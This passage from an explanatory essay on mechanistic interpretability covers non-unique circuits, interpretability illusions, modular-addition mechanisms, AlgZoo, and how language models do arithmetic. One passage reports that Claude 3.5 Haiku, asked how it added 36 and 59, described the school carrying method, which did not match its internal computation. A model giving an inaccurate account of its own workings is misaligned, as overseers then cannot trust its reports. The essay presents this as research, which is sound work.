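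The team's list of readings for one circuit from a similar network shows how such large numbers arise. The circuit has two neurons in its first hidden layer, and each neuron's activation falls as more inputs are 1. With a low cut-off, the activation is above the cut-off unless both inputs are 1, so the neuron looks like a "not both" gate. With a high cut-off, the activation is above the cut-off only when both inputs are 0, so the neuron looks like a "neither" gate. The circuit needs one gate of each kind, and either neuron can be read as either gate.

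Some of these rivals differ only in their labels. The circuit has 24 valid readings, but they use only six sets of cut-offs, and readings with the same cut-offs match for every neuron on every input. The figure of 45,543 therefore probably overstates how many different accounts there are. For example, in one reading a later neuron computes "not both, or neither", while in another it copies "not both". These could differ only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which never happens. An intervention could separate such readings by forcing that combination. But interventions don't remove the whole problem, since all 159 assignments had passed them.

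The team trained networks on various logic gates, with between two and five neurons in each hidden layer. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the team skipped the larger circuits to save time.

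When the team trained networks with three neurons per layer on several gates at once, the number of explanations instead fell with each added gate up to four, then showed no clear change. The team had expected a fall because a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only its final layers, which were again three neurons wide, and found 3,209 circuits that passed. The problem therefore also occurs outside artificial logic puzzles, although the part they searched was still tiny.

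### Matching any algorithm to any network

In an intervention test, the researcher chooses how to translate the network's activations into the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this translation can be as complicated as the researcher likes, any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be numbered, that different inputs always produce different activations, that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.

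To see how the proof works, suppose the network that adds *a*, *b* and *c* really computes *b* + *c* first, and a researcher wants to show that it computes *a* + *b* first. Different inputs produce different activations, so the translation can give every input its own code number and write that code into every new coordinate. The researcher labels one coordinate "*a* + *b*". The code in that coordinate identifies the whole input, so anyone can use it to work out *a* + *b* or anything else about the input.

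The researcher then runs the swap from the earlier example, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source. After the swap, one coordinate contains the code for (4, 5, 7) and the rest contain the code for (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the researcher can choose which activation it translates back into, and picks one that makes the network output 12, as the algorithm predicts. Doing the same for every other swap gives the explanation a perfect score, because the researcher has written the right answers into the translation.

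This proof covers only networks that can do the task, but in experiments the team also matched algorithms to networks that can't. One task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. The team tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, using a second neural network as the translation. When the translation was complex enough, the algorithm matched models with random weights almost perfectly. It also matched the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, though less closely.

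These false matches scored low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the sentences used to fit the translation. The proof guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, most often rotations of the coordinate axes. A linear translation applies one rule to all activations, so a researcher can't choose a separate answer for each swap. In the mango task, linear translations came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model with 410 million weights. During training, their scores rose at roughly the same time as the model's own performance.

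This restriction assumes that networks store information along straight directions, so a linear translation may miss a quantity stored in some other way, such as along a curve. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, which store the symbols in a non-linear form called an "onion". When that paper appeared, nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, so the assumption may often be safe. But a test that relies on the assumption can't also confirm it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find the linear account more plausible in the mango task but admit they can't formally justify that preference.

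### Interventions that use inactive pathways

Linear translations can mislead too. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned about interventions that copy a single direction of an activation from one run into another. Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates, a signal and a switch. The signal is 1 when the prompt is about Rome and −1 when it is about Paris, but no later layer uses it. The switch is 0 for both cities, although raising it to 1 would make later layers output "Rome". The activations are therefore (1, 0) for Rome and (−1, 0) for Paris.

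A researcher now takes the Rome run's value along the diagonal, the direction halfway between the signal and the switch, and copies it into the Paris run. This shifts the Paris activation along the diagonal to (0, 1). The switch has gone from 0 to 1, so the network answers "Rome". This happens only because the intervention connects an unused signal to a switch that neither prompt changes on its own. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores the city along the diagonal and uses it to choose its answer.

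Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine representation can include a part that later layers ignore. Suppose the network stores Rome as (1, 1) and Paris as (−1, −1), while later layers still read only the switch. The diagonal is the right description of how this layer represents the city, even though later layers ignore half of it. A rule against every intervention that involves an unused direction would reject this correct explanation. They also pointed out that their method's explanations still predict a network's behaviour and allow people to control it.

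Both sides have a point, and a researcher can often tell the genuine case from the illusion, because the switch changes with the city during ordinary runs in the genuine case and stays fixed in the illusion. Méloux and colleagues think that stating an explanation's purpose resolves the dispute. Doing so settles whether the illusion matters to a particular user, but whether a pathway is active in ordinary runs is a fact that doesn't depend on what the user wants.

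Checking for inactive pathways still isn't enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a linear translation can also join two directions that a network does use, but for unrelated purposes. They tested a rule that no English speaker follows, in which "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" a plural one. The language model Pythia-1b doesn't follow it either, but it has one direction that separates men from women and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear translation joined them into one apparent feature, and swapping that feature between sentences pushed the model towards verbs that fit the false rule. Rotations did this less reliably than translations that could also stretch two of the coordinates, but the team proved that even rotations can produce such features under stricter conditions.

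The same thing happened with a more plausible rule. In 27 + 64 the units add up to 11, so a person carries 1 to the tens. Llama 3.1 8B gets about 99% of such sums right, and the designers of a benchmark had suggested that a model might represent the carried 1. The team found a linear feature that behaved as if it represented the carried 1. Copying the feature's value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind usually worked.

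Two further checks suggested that the model doesn't use this feature to add. Removing it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though self-repair could have hidden a larger fall. The team could also use the same signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which carrying never does. For comparison, they examined a feature the model does use, which makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. For that feature, the direction that separated the inputs and the direction that controlled the output could be aligned, whereas in the false cases they were at right angles.

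### Different circuits for the same computation

A network could have many valid circuits but only one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. The study kept the task the same but varied how common the copied items were in the models' training data. A standard search program then found 75 circuits.

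The circuits for rare and common items had different connections, and those for rare items were larger. But circuits found with one group of items worked about as well on the others, so these differences are not good evidence that the models copy rare and common items in different ways. The connections that most circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches with items of the same frequency also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues concluded that the program picks from many interchangeable circuits that carry out the same computation.

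To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests showed that the circuits for the two rules did different things. The experiment on copying compared connections between whole components, so it could have missed differences within a component.

Researchers can similarly misread rival groups of neurons. The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires. He used three smaller models and questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question he selected 12 neurons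 and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activations in each subset with those from a simpler question about the intermediate step, such as which country the tower is in.

Replacing the full group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, for example from "Paris" to "France". In 17 of those 28, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change the answer. This could happen without two mechanisms, because the neurons' effects mostly added up. Different subsets may each have had enough effect to change a close decision, just as different groups of voters can each swing a close election. Consistent with this, separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its answer was lower, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the results,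 so this comparison is only exploratory.

Méloux and colleagues accept that their small networks are very different from language models, but they say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Their own results don't settle whether it does, because wider networks had more explanations and networks with more tasks had fewer, while a language model is both wide and trained on a huge variety of text. Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, so their counts don't carry over. The experiments on language models show that a circuit or a linear feature can pass a standard test without being the only one that passes, or even being genuine, but not that a language model has two incompatible mechanisms that no test could tell apart.

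### Ruling out rivals

Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity, the obvious criterion for choosing between explanations, did not narrow them down to one. They also ask whether it makes sense to reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

A stricter standard would also require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Suppose pathways A and B can each produce a behaviour without the other. A circuit that contains only A passes the usual test, and so does one that contains only B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding interventions on single components resolves this particular ambiguity. If A were the whole mechanism, disabling it would stop the behaviour, but the behaviour continues because B still produces it. The better explanation includes both pathways, either of which is enough.

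However, no single test is likely to settle every case. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats a match under interventions as necessary but not sufficient for a valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues recommend a framework borrowed from neuroscience, in which researchers trust an explanation more when it passes several different kinds of test. For example, the carried-1 feature passed the swap test, but removing it and examining its geometry both raised doubts.

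Researchers can also state their assumptions so that others know what to check. *Position* (2026) lists assumptions that researchers often leave unstated when they use common methods. For instance, someone who copies activations between runs assumes that the chosen components include every relevant pathway and that the intervention doesn't activate an otherwise inactive one.

Supporters of the Explanatory View reply more generally that it would be a miracle for an explanation to succeed if it were far from the truth. This argument is weak for the XOR network, which has only four possible inputs, so a wrong reading of a neuron can easily pass all four tests by luck. An explanation that correctly predicts activations for millions of varied inputs has passed far more tests.

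In the mango experiment, the false matches succeeded on familiar names and failed on new ones. An explanation's success is therefore evidence of its truth only if the researcher didn't fit it to the test cases or to very similar ones. Even then, two different explanations could both be approximately true.

### Whether it matters if several explanations fit

People who care only about prediction and control may not mind having several explanations. If every explanation correctly predicts what the network will do, they can pick the most convenient one. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided people state what they want the explanation for.

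A user with a practical goal doesn't need to find the network's one true mechanism, but does need to rule out rival explanations that would lead to a different decision. Suppose an engineer wants to remove an unwanted behaviour that pathways A and B can each produce. The explanation "A causes it" may predict the network's outputs perfectly, but an engineer who relies on it will remove A and find that the behaviour remains. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise argues that success on a proxy task supports a broader claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail at the real goal.

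Physics has rival descriptions that never lead to different decisions. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics. Take a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, at a distance *x* from its resting point and moving at speed *v*. The Lagrangian form starts from the difference between the energy of motion and the energy stored in the spring,

*L* = ½*mv*² − ½*kx*²,

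and leads to a single equation for the acceleration *a*, *ma* = −*kx*. The Hamiltonian form uses momentum, *p* = *mv*, in place of speed and starts from the sum of the two energies,

*H* = *p*²/2*m* + ½*kx*².

It leads to two equations, one for the position, which changes at the rate *p*/*m*, and one for the momentum, which changes at the rate −*kx*. Combining them gives *ma* = −*kx* again. The two forms use different basic quantities but predict the same motion in every experiment, and physicists choose whichever makes a problem easier.

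Some explanations of a network are related in this way. XOR can be written as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". Both versions use the intermediate results "A or B" and "A and B", and they give the same output whatever values an intervention assigns to those results. No experiment on those results could favour one version, so either will do. The claims "the model adds by using this carried 1" and "the model adds without using it" are not equivalent, because they imply different results when someone removes the feature that represents the carried 1.

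## How far people have stated the mechanisms of trained networks

Researchers have described in detail the mechanisms of a few small networks trained on arithmetic, but only fragments of the mechanisms in language models. Later work corrected or disputed several accounts of the small networks, even though those accounts had passed their tests.

### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which the count starts again at a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In the network's sums, it started again at 113. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers during training and eventually got almost all the others right.

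On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network does something similar, but it stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle and not the angle itself. The angle for a number *a* is *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

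cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 10 and 3 on the clock, the first line gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°. The network then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest, at 1, only for the right answer.

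With a single frequency, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score of 1 to tell them apart reliably. At frequency 14, one such answer is the number 8 places above the right one, but the same number scores −0.99 at frequency 35. The network used five frequencies. If they count equally, this wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

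Nanda and colleagues tested this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. They also found formulas for 433 of the 512 neurons, and when they replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas' values, the network's error measure rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, while removing everything except those five made it perform slightly better.

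The account also explained why the network improved suddenly during training. The network soon memorised its training pairs, but it failed on new pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. The team tracked the five frequencies separately and saw the general method start to form after about 1,400 passes. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the general method. The team had to analyse the finished network first to know which frequencies to track.

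The formulas did not fit the remaining 79 neurons well, and nobody had shown how the neurons carry out the multiplications in the two identities.

### A second method for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the Clock and reported that similar networks often use a different one. They trained transformers on addition in which totals wrap around to 0 at 59. Attention normally controls how much a transformer takes from each input, but in some of the networks they fixed it so that both numbers always counted equally.

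Those networks seemed to average the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre, 15° clockwise from 12. So do the midpoints of 11 and 2 and every other pair that adds up to 1 o'clock. Each possible answer has its own line, like a cut through a pizza, so the researchers called this method the Pizza. Unlike the Clock, it has a weakness when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 10 and 4 add up to 2 o'clock, and 11 and 5 add up to 4 o'clock, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

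The weakness makes the methods distinguishable, because the Pizza's score has an extra factor:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with only one circle and 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

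The networks switched abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock as Zhong and colleagues moved from fixed to ordinary attention. Both methods need numbers arranged in circles, but only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged them that way. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

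Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the neurons contribute in a Pizza network. The network has to double an angle, because the line at 15° stands for the answer at 30°. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the neurons do this by trying every input, which didn't show how. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons divide into groups, one for each main frequency, and that each group approximates an area under a curve:

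∫ max(0, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron in a group supplies one thin rectangle, and the rectangles add up to nearly the exact area. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The same description fitted another 150 networks, and the team used it to put a limit on the neurons' error without trying every input, as in the compact proofs described earlier. They also found additional frequencies, twice the main ones, that make up for the Pizza's weakness with opposite pairs.

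### Whether the two methods are really one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks use versions of one method, which resembles a classical theorem about remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 14 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. A prime such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors like this, but each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on its circle, and combining a few frequencies leaves only one candidate. On this account, the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the number at which the sums start again. The team found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

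Much of the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), concluding that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They downloaded a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at all the neurons for one frequency together. The inputs to those neurons formed the same filled disc as in a Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

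If they are right, the field's best-known success was wrong about one step. Its account of the circles, the frequencies and the final scores would still be correct, but the network would at first average the two points instead of multiplying sines and cosines. The 2023 tests could easily have missed this, because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' activations with products of waves. Such products can also approximate the output of a neuron that adds two waves and replaces negative sums with zero, so the fit doesn't show that the network multiplies anything.

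The matter isn't settled, because the two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared do behave differently. The Pizza network got 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85 on a scale of how much the scores for correct answers depend on the distance between *a* and *b*, where 0 means entirely and 1 means not at all. Part of the disagreement is about how different two computations must be to count as different methods.

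### Multiplication and shuffled cards

Networks trained on modular multiplication looked much less orderly than those trained on modular addition. Researchers who broke their activations down into waves found nearly every frequency instead of a handful, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the analysis. Multiplication modulo 7 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 7, and every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3. For example, 3² = 9 leaves 2, 3³ = 27 leaves 6, and 3⁵ = 243 leaves 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can therefore add the exponents 2 and 3 and look up 3⁵, which gives 5, the same remainder that 12 leaves. When the numbers are reordered by exponent, a few frequencies are enough to describe the activations, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

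Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, points out that people could decode the modular-addition network only because they recognised the mathematics of waves in it. The multiplication networks support this point, since they looked disordered until someone tried a more suitable branch of the same mathematics.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for a method that covers many tasks of this kind. Each task uses a group, which is a set of actions that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. In the card task, a network receives two shuffles and must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. The researchers proposed that networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the result with the matrix for each possible answer. Modular addition would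 be the case in which the matrices are rotations. Their evidence was similar to that for the Clock.

Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks on the same shuffles and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). They found neurons that sort shuffles into classes, such as the 24 shuffles that move the top card to the bottom. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place, and the second moves the third card to the bottom, the combined shuffle belongs to that class. Several such facts together leave only one possible answer, so the network doesn't have to multiply matrices. McCracken and colleagues regard this result as refuting the claim that networks use the matrix method for every group.

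The matrix account could pass its tests because the two accounts overlap mathematically. A neuron that responds to where one card goes also produces a pattern that fits a few of the matrices, so finding those matrices in the activations supports both accounts.

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues then combined parts of both earlier accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They turned their account into a compact proof, which guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on shuffles of five cards. They couldn't get a meaningful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. This is good evidence that the new account captures more of the mechanism, although more than half of the networks still lack the 95% guarantee.

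### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as a challenge to people who want to understand networks fully. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but did not succeed.

The networks they studied longest process a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. For the list 4, 9, 1, 7, the answer is the fourth position. Each network has a few neurons that serve as its memory, and it updates all of them after each number.

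The smallest version handles two numbers with 10 weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. The possible inputs fall into six regions, and within each region the network's choice depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right choice. In the other two, the choice would always be right if the two weights in the difference were equal. They are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network fails only when the two numbers are nearly equal. From this, ARC could calculate the error rate without running the network. On the measure of surprise described earlier, the explanation comes to about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausibly the lowest possible.

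ARC would not accept such a case-by-case explanation for a longer list, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the list's length. The network with 32 weights takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to treat many of its cases together.

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC identified what five of the neurons do. Two of them track the largest number so far, which always equals the sum of their values. After each new number *x*, one neuron becomes the sum of the pair's old values, and the other becomes *x* minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. If the list begins 3, 1, 5, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). The other three neurons track related quantities, such as the largest number apart from the second most recent one.

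Using this idea, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but most neurons in the trained network don't correspond to any in the handmade one. ARC described five of the trained network's 16 neurons, but only approximately, and the errors become more serious for neurons that depend on several others. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have strong connections to many others, so ARC couldn't separate them into small groups.

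Readers took up the challenge in the comments on ARC's announcement. One found a formula that closely predicts four of the neurons from the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared, but hadn't fully worked out how the weights produce this behaviour. Another found that the network makes no mistakes when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, so its errors come from interference by the other eight. Disabling almost any neuron badly reduced the network's accuracy.

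A later comment described the 16 activations as following a spiral whose final angle indicates a position in the list. Someone asked whether this description could be used to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights. The reply gave a partial method: if one knows which neurons are active at each step, the whole calculation reduces to ordinary matrix multiplication, with a different matrix for each pair of positions. None of these readers claimed to have produced the accuracy estimate that ARC had asked for.

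The network that Nanda and colleagues explained has more than 200,000 weights, so size alone doesn't make a network hard to explain. Its task, modular addition, has a great deal of symmetry, which mathematicians had studied for centuries. Finding the second-largest number in a list has less symmetry. ARC also set a harder test, which is to estimate how often the network is wrong. Nanda and colleagues could leave 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained, but small unexplained effects may determine which answers are wrong.

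### How language models add

Language models learn to add from text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, adds 36 and 59. They trained more readable components to imitate parts of the model and followed how these components influenced one another. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, while a parallel pathway computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for instance, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

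When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This method gives the right answer to every sum, so the model's account is behaviourally faithful, but its steps do not match the computation the researchers had found inside the model. The result fits the evidence in the previous section that an apparent "carried 1" played little part in another language model's additions.

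The tracing is also limited because its readable components only approximate the model and it takes the model's attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, had described a less tidy mechanism. In several openly available models, including Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the researchers found that a small share of neurons mattered for arithmetic, and that each seemed to follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180 and raise the score of every number in that range, while another does the same for numbers that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number. No single rule determines the answer, but more rules raise the score of the correct number than of any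 other. The neurons that the researchers sorted into types of rule together accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported a more orderly method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, which again included Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They found that the models represent numbers on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a straight line for overall size. To add 36 and 59 on the circle that repeats every 10, for example, six tenths of a turn and nine tenths add up to one and a half turns, ending at the position for 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the two numbers add up to 0.95 of a turn, the position for 95. The neighbouring answers 94 and 96 are close to 95 on that circle, but the circles that repeat more often separate them. This method is a version of the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark confirmed by intervention that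 the models use these representations, but they did not know exactly how the neurons combine two numbers into their sum, the same step that remained obscure in the modular-addition networks.

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but it also responds at one point on the circle that repeats every 10. A network could use many such rules to carry out addition on circles. The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku could correspond to the circle for the last digit and the line for overall size. The accounts would then describe one mechanism at different levels of detail, though Claude is a different model from the others and the evidence from it may not apply to them.

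The two explanations would predict different results in unusual cases. A single general method should work about equally well for all numbers in the range it covers. A model with a collection of separate rules could lack a useful rule for particular sums, and it would fail on those while succeeding on their neighbours. Removing one rule should also damage the sums it applies to more than others. Nikankin and colleagues found roughly this when they disabled neurons, but their result doesn't rule out the circles, since a neuron may contribute to only part of a circle.

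### Networks trained to be easier to explain

Leo Gao's team at OpenAI changed the networks instead of improving the tools for interpreting them. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), they trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then affect only a few others, so there are fewer connections to trace.

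The team tested the networks on 20 simple tasks. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that passed the test described earlier with the rest of the network fixed at its average values. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary transformers that predict text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, and a person can follow the whole circuit that does this. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

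Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average, and they then used long lists to make the network choose the wrong closing bracket.

These sparse transformers need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary ones of the same ability. They are also new networks, so a circuit found in one of them doesn't explain how an existing language model does the same task. The team has begun to train translations between the activations of sparse and ordinary networks, but any claim about the ordinary network depends on the translation's accuracy.

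### How hard it is to find a circuit

Finding circuits may also be difficult in principle. A network with 512 neurons has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible subsets of neurons, and no computer could test them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham asked in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024) whether a cleverer method could find circuits without testing every subset.

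For many kinds of circuit that researchers look for, nobody knows a search method that is both always right and always fast. One example is the smallest subset of neurons that keeps a network's output the same for a given input. Researchers have proved that finding this subset belongs to a large family of problems that all lack such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding a circuit that works for every input is harder still. Many of these problems stay hard even if the network has only a few layers, or if people accept a circuit that is only approximately the smallest.

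These theorems are about methods that must work for every possible network, including ones designed to be as difficult as possible. A problem can be hard in this sense and still be manageable in most cases that arise in practice. For example, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through every list of cities, but in 2006 a team found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. Trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier, as the sparse transformers were designed to have. The theorems don't show how common such regularities are.

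Circuits are also easier to find when they have to meet weaker requirements. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is easy to find a circuit with at least one indispensable part. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks, then put the last one back. That neuron is indispensable to the circuit that remains. This takes at most 512 tests in a network of 512 neurons, but the circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

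The theorems also don't cover the ways people find mechanisms without searching through subsets. For example, Nanda and colleagues noticed periodic patterns in their network's weights, worked out which frequencies it used, and could then sort most of its 512 neurons by frequency.

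## Whether networks use concepts that people lack

A network can be hard to understand because so many of its parts affect one another, just as a proof with ten thousand steps is hard to follow even if every term in it is familiar. This seems to be why some of the small AlgZoo networks remain unexplained. Even a network with few parts could be hard to understand if it relied on distinctions that mean nothing to people.

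Barez and colleagues define a concept as a coherent unit of information that a network reuses, whether or not it has a natural human description. This definition includes concepts that people lack. They add that researchers have mostly studied concepts that people readily understand. The lack of well-documented examples of other concepts is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

### Explanatory Optimism

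In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi write *C*_M for the set of concepts a machine uses and *C*_H for the set people have. The machine's concepts that people lack, *C*_M \ *C*_H, are unfamiliar, but people may be able to learn some of them with effort or a good explanation. Alien concepts are those that nobody can effectively translate into human terms.

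A concept isn't alien in this sense just because a person's language has no word for it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, where English speakers can say "blue" for both. An English speaker can learn the difference in a minute.

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, alien concepts don't matter much. The strong form says that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, provided it contains implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to "some explanatory complexity class". The weak form replaces "everything" with "most", and researchers might measure "most" by how much of a model's behaviour they can account for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability research depends on at least the weak form, and that a convincing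 argument against it should make researchers reconsider what they work on.

They offer no argument that either form is true, and they leave it to others to define the complexity class, state the principle precisely and prove or refute it. They do offer an analogy with computers, from the physicist David Deutsch. A cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. Computers above a fairly low threshold differ in speed and storage but not in what they can compute. If there is a similar threshold for explanation and people have crossed it, a more capable mind might think faster than people do without having any explanation that people could never understand.

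The analogy does not fully support the principle. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation that a network performs, but working through AlexNet's arithmetic for one photograph would teach them nothing about how it recognises dogs. The theory of universal computers is about carrying out steps, and no theorem connects this with understanding them. The principle also relies on a complexity class that it leaves undefined. If the class is defined as the intelligences that people can understand, the principle is true by definition and uninformative. An independent definition would require showing that people and the AI systems in question both belong to the class.

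### Understanding with enough time and notes

The strong form allows people "sufficient time", concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. These allowances are reasonable up to a point, since people need time and written notes to learn calculus. But unlimited allowances would remove the difference between a long explanation and a meaningless one.

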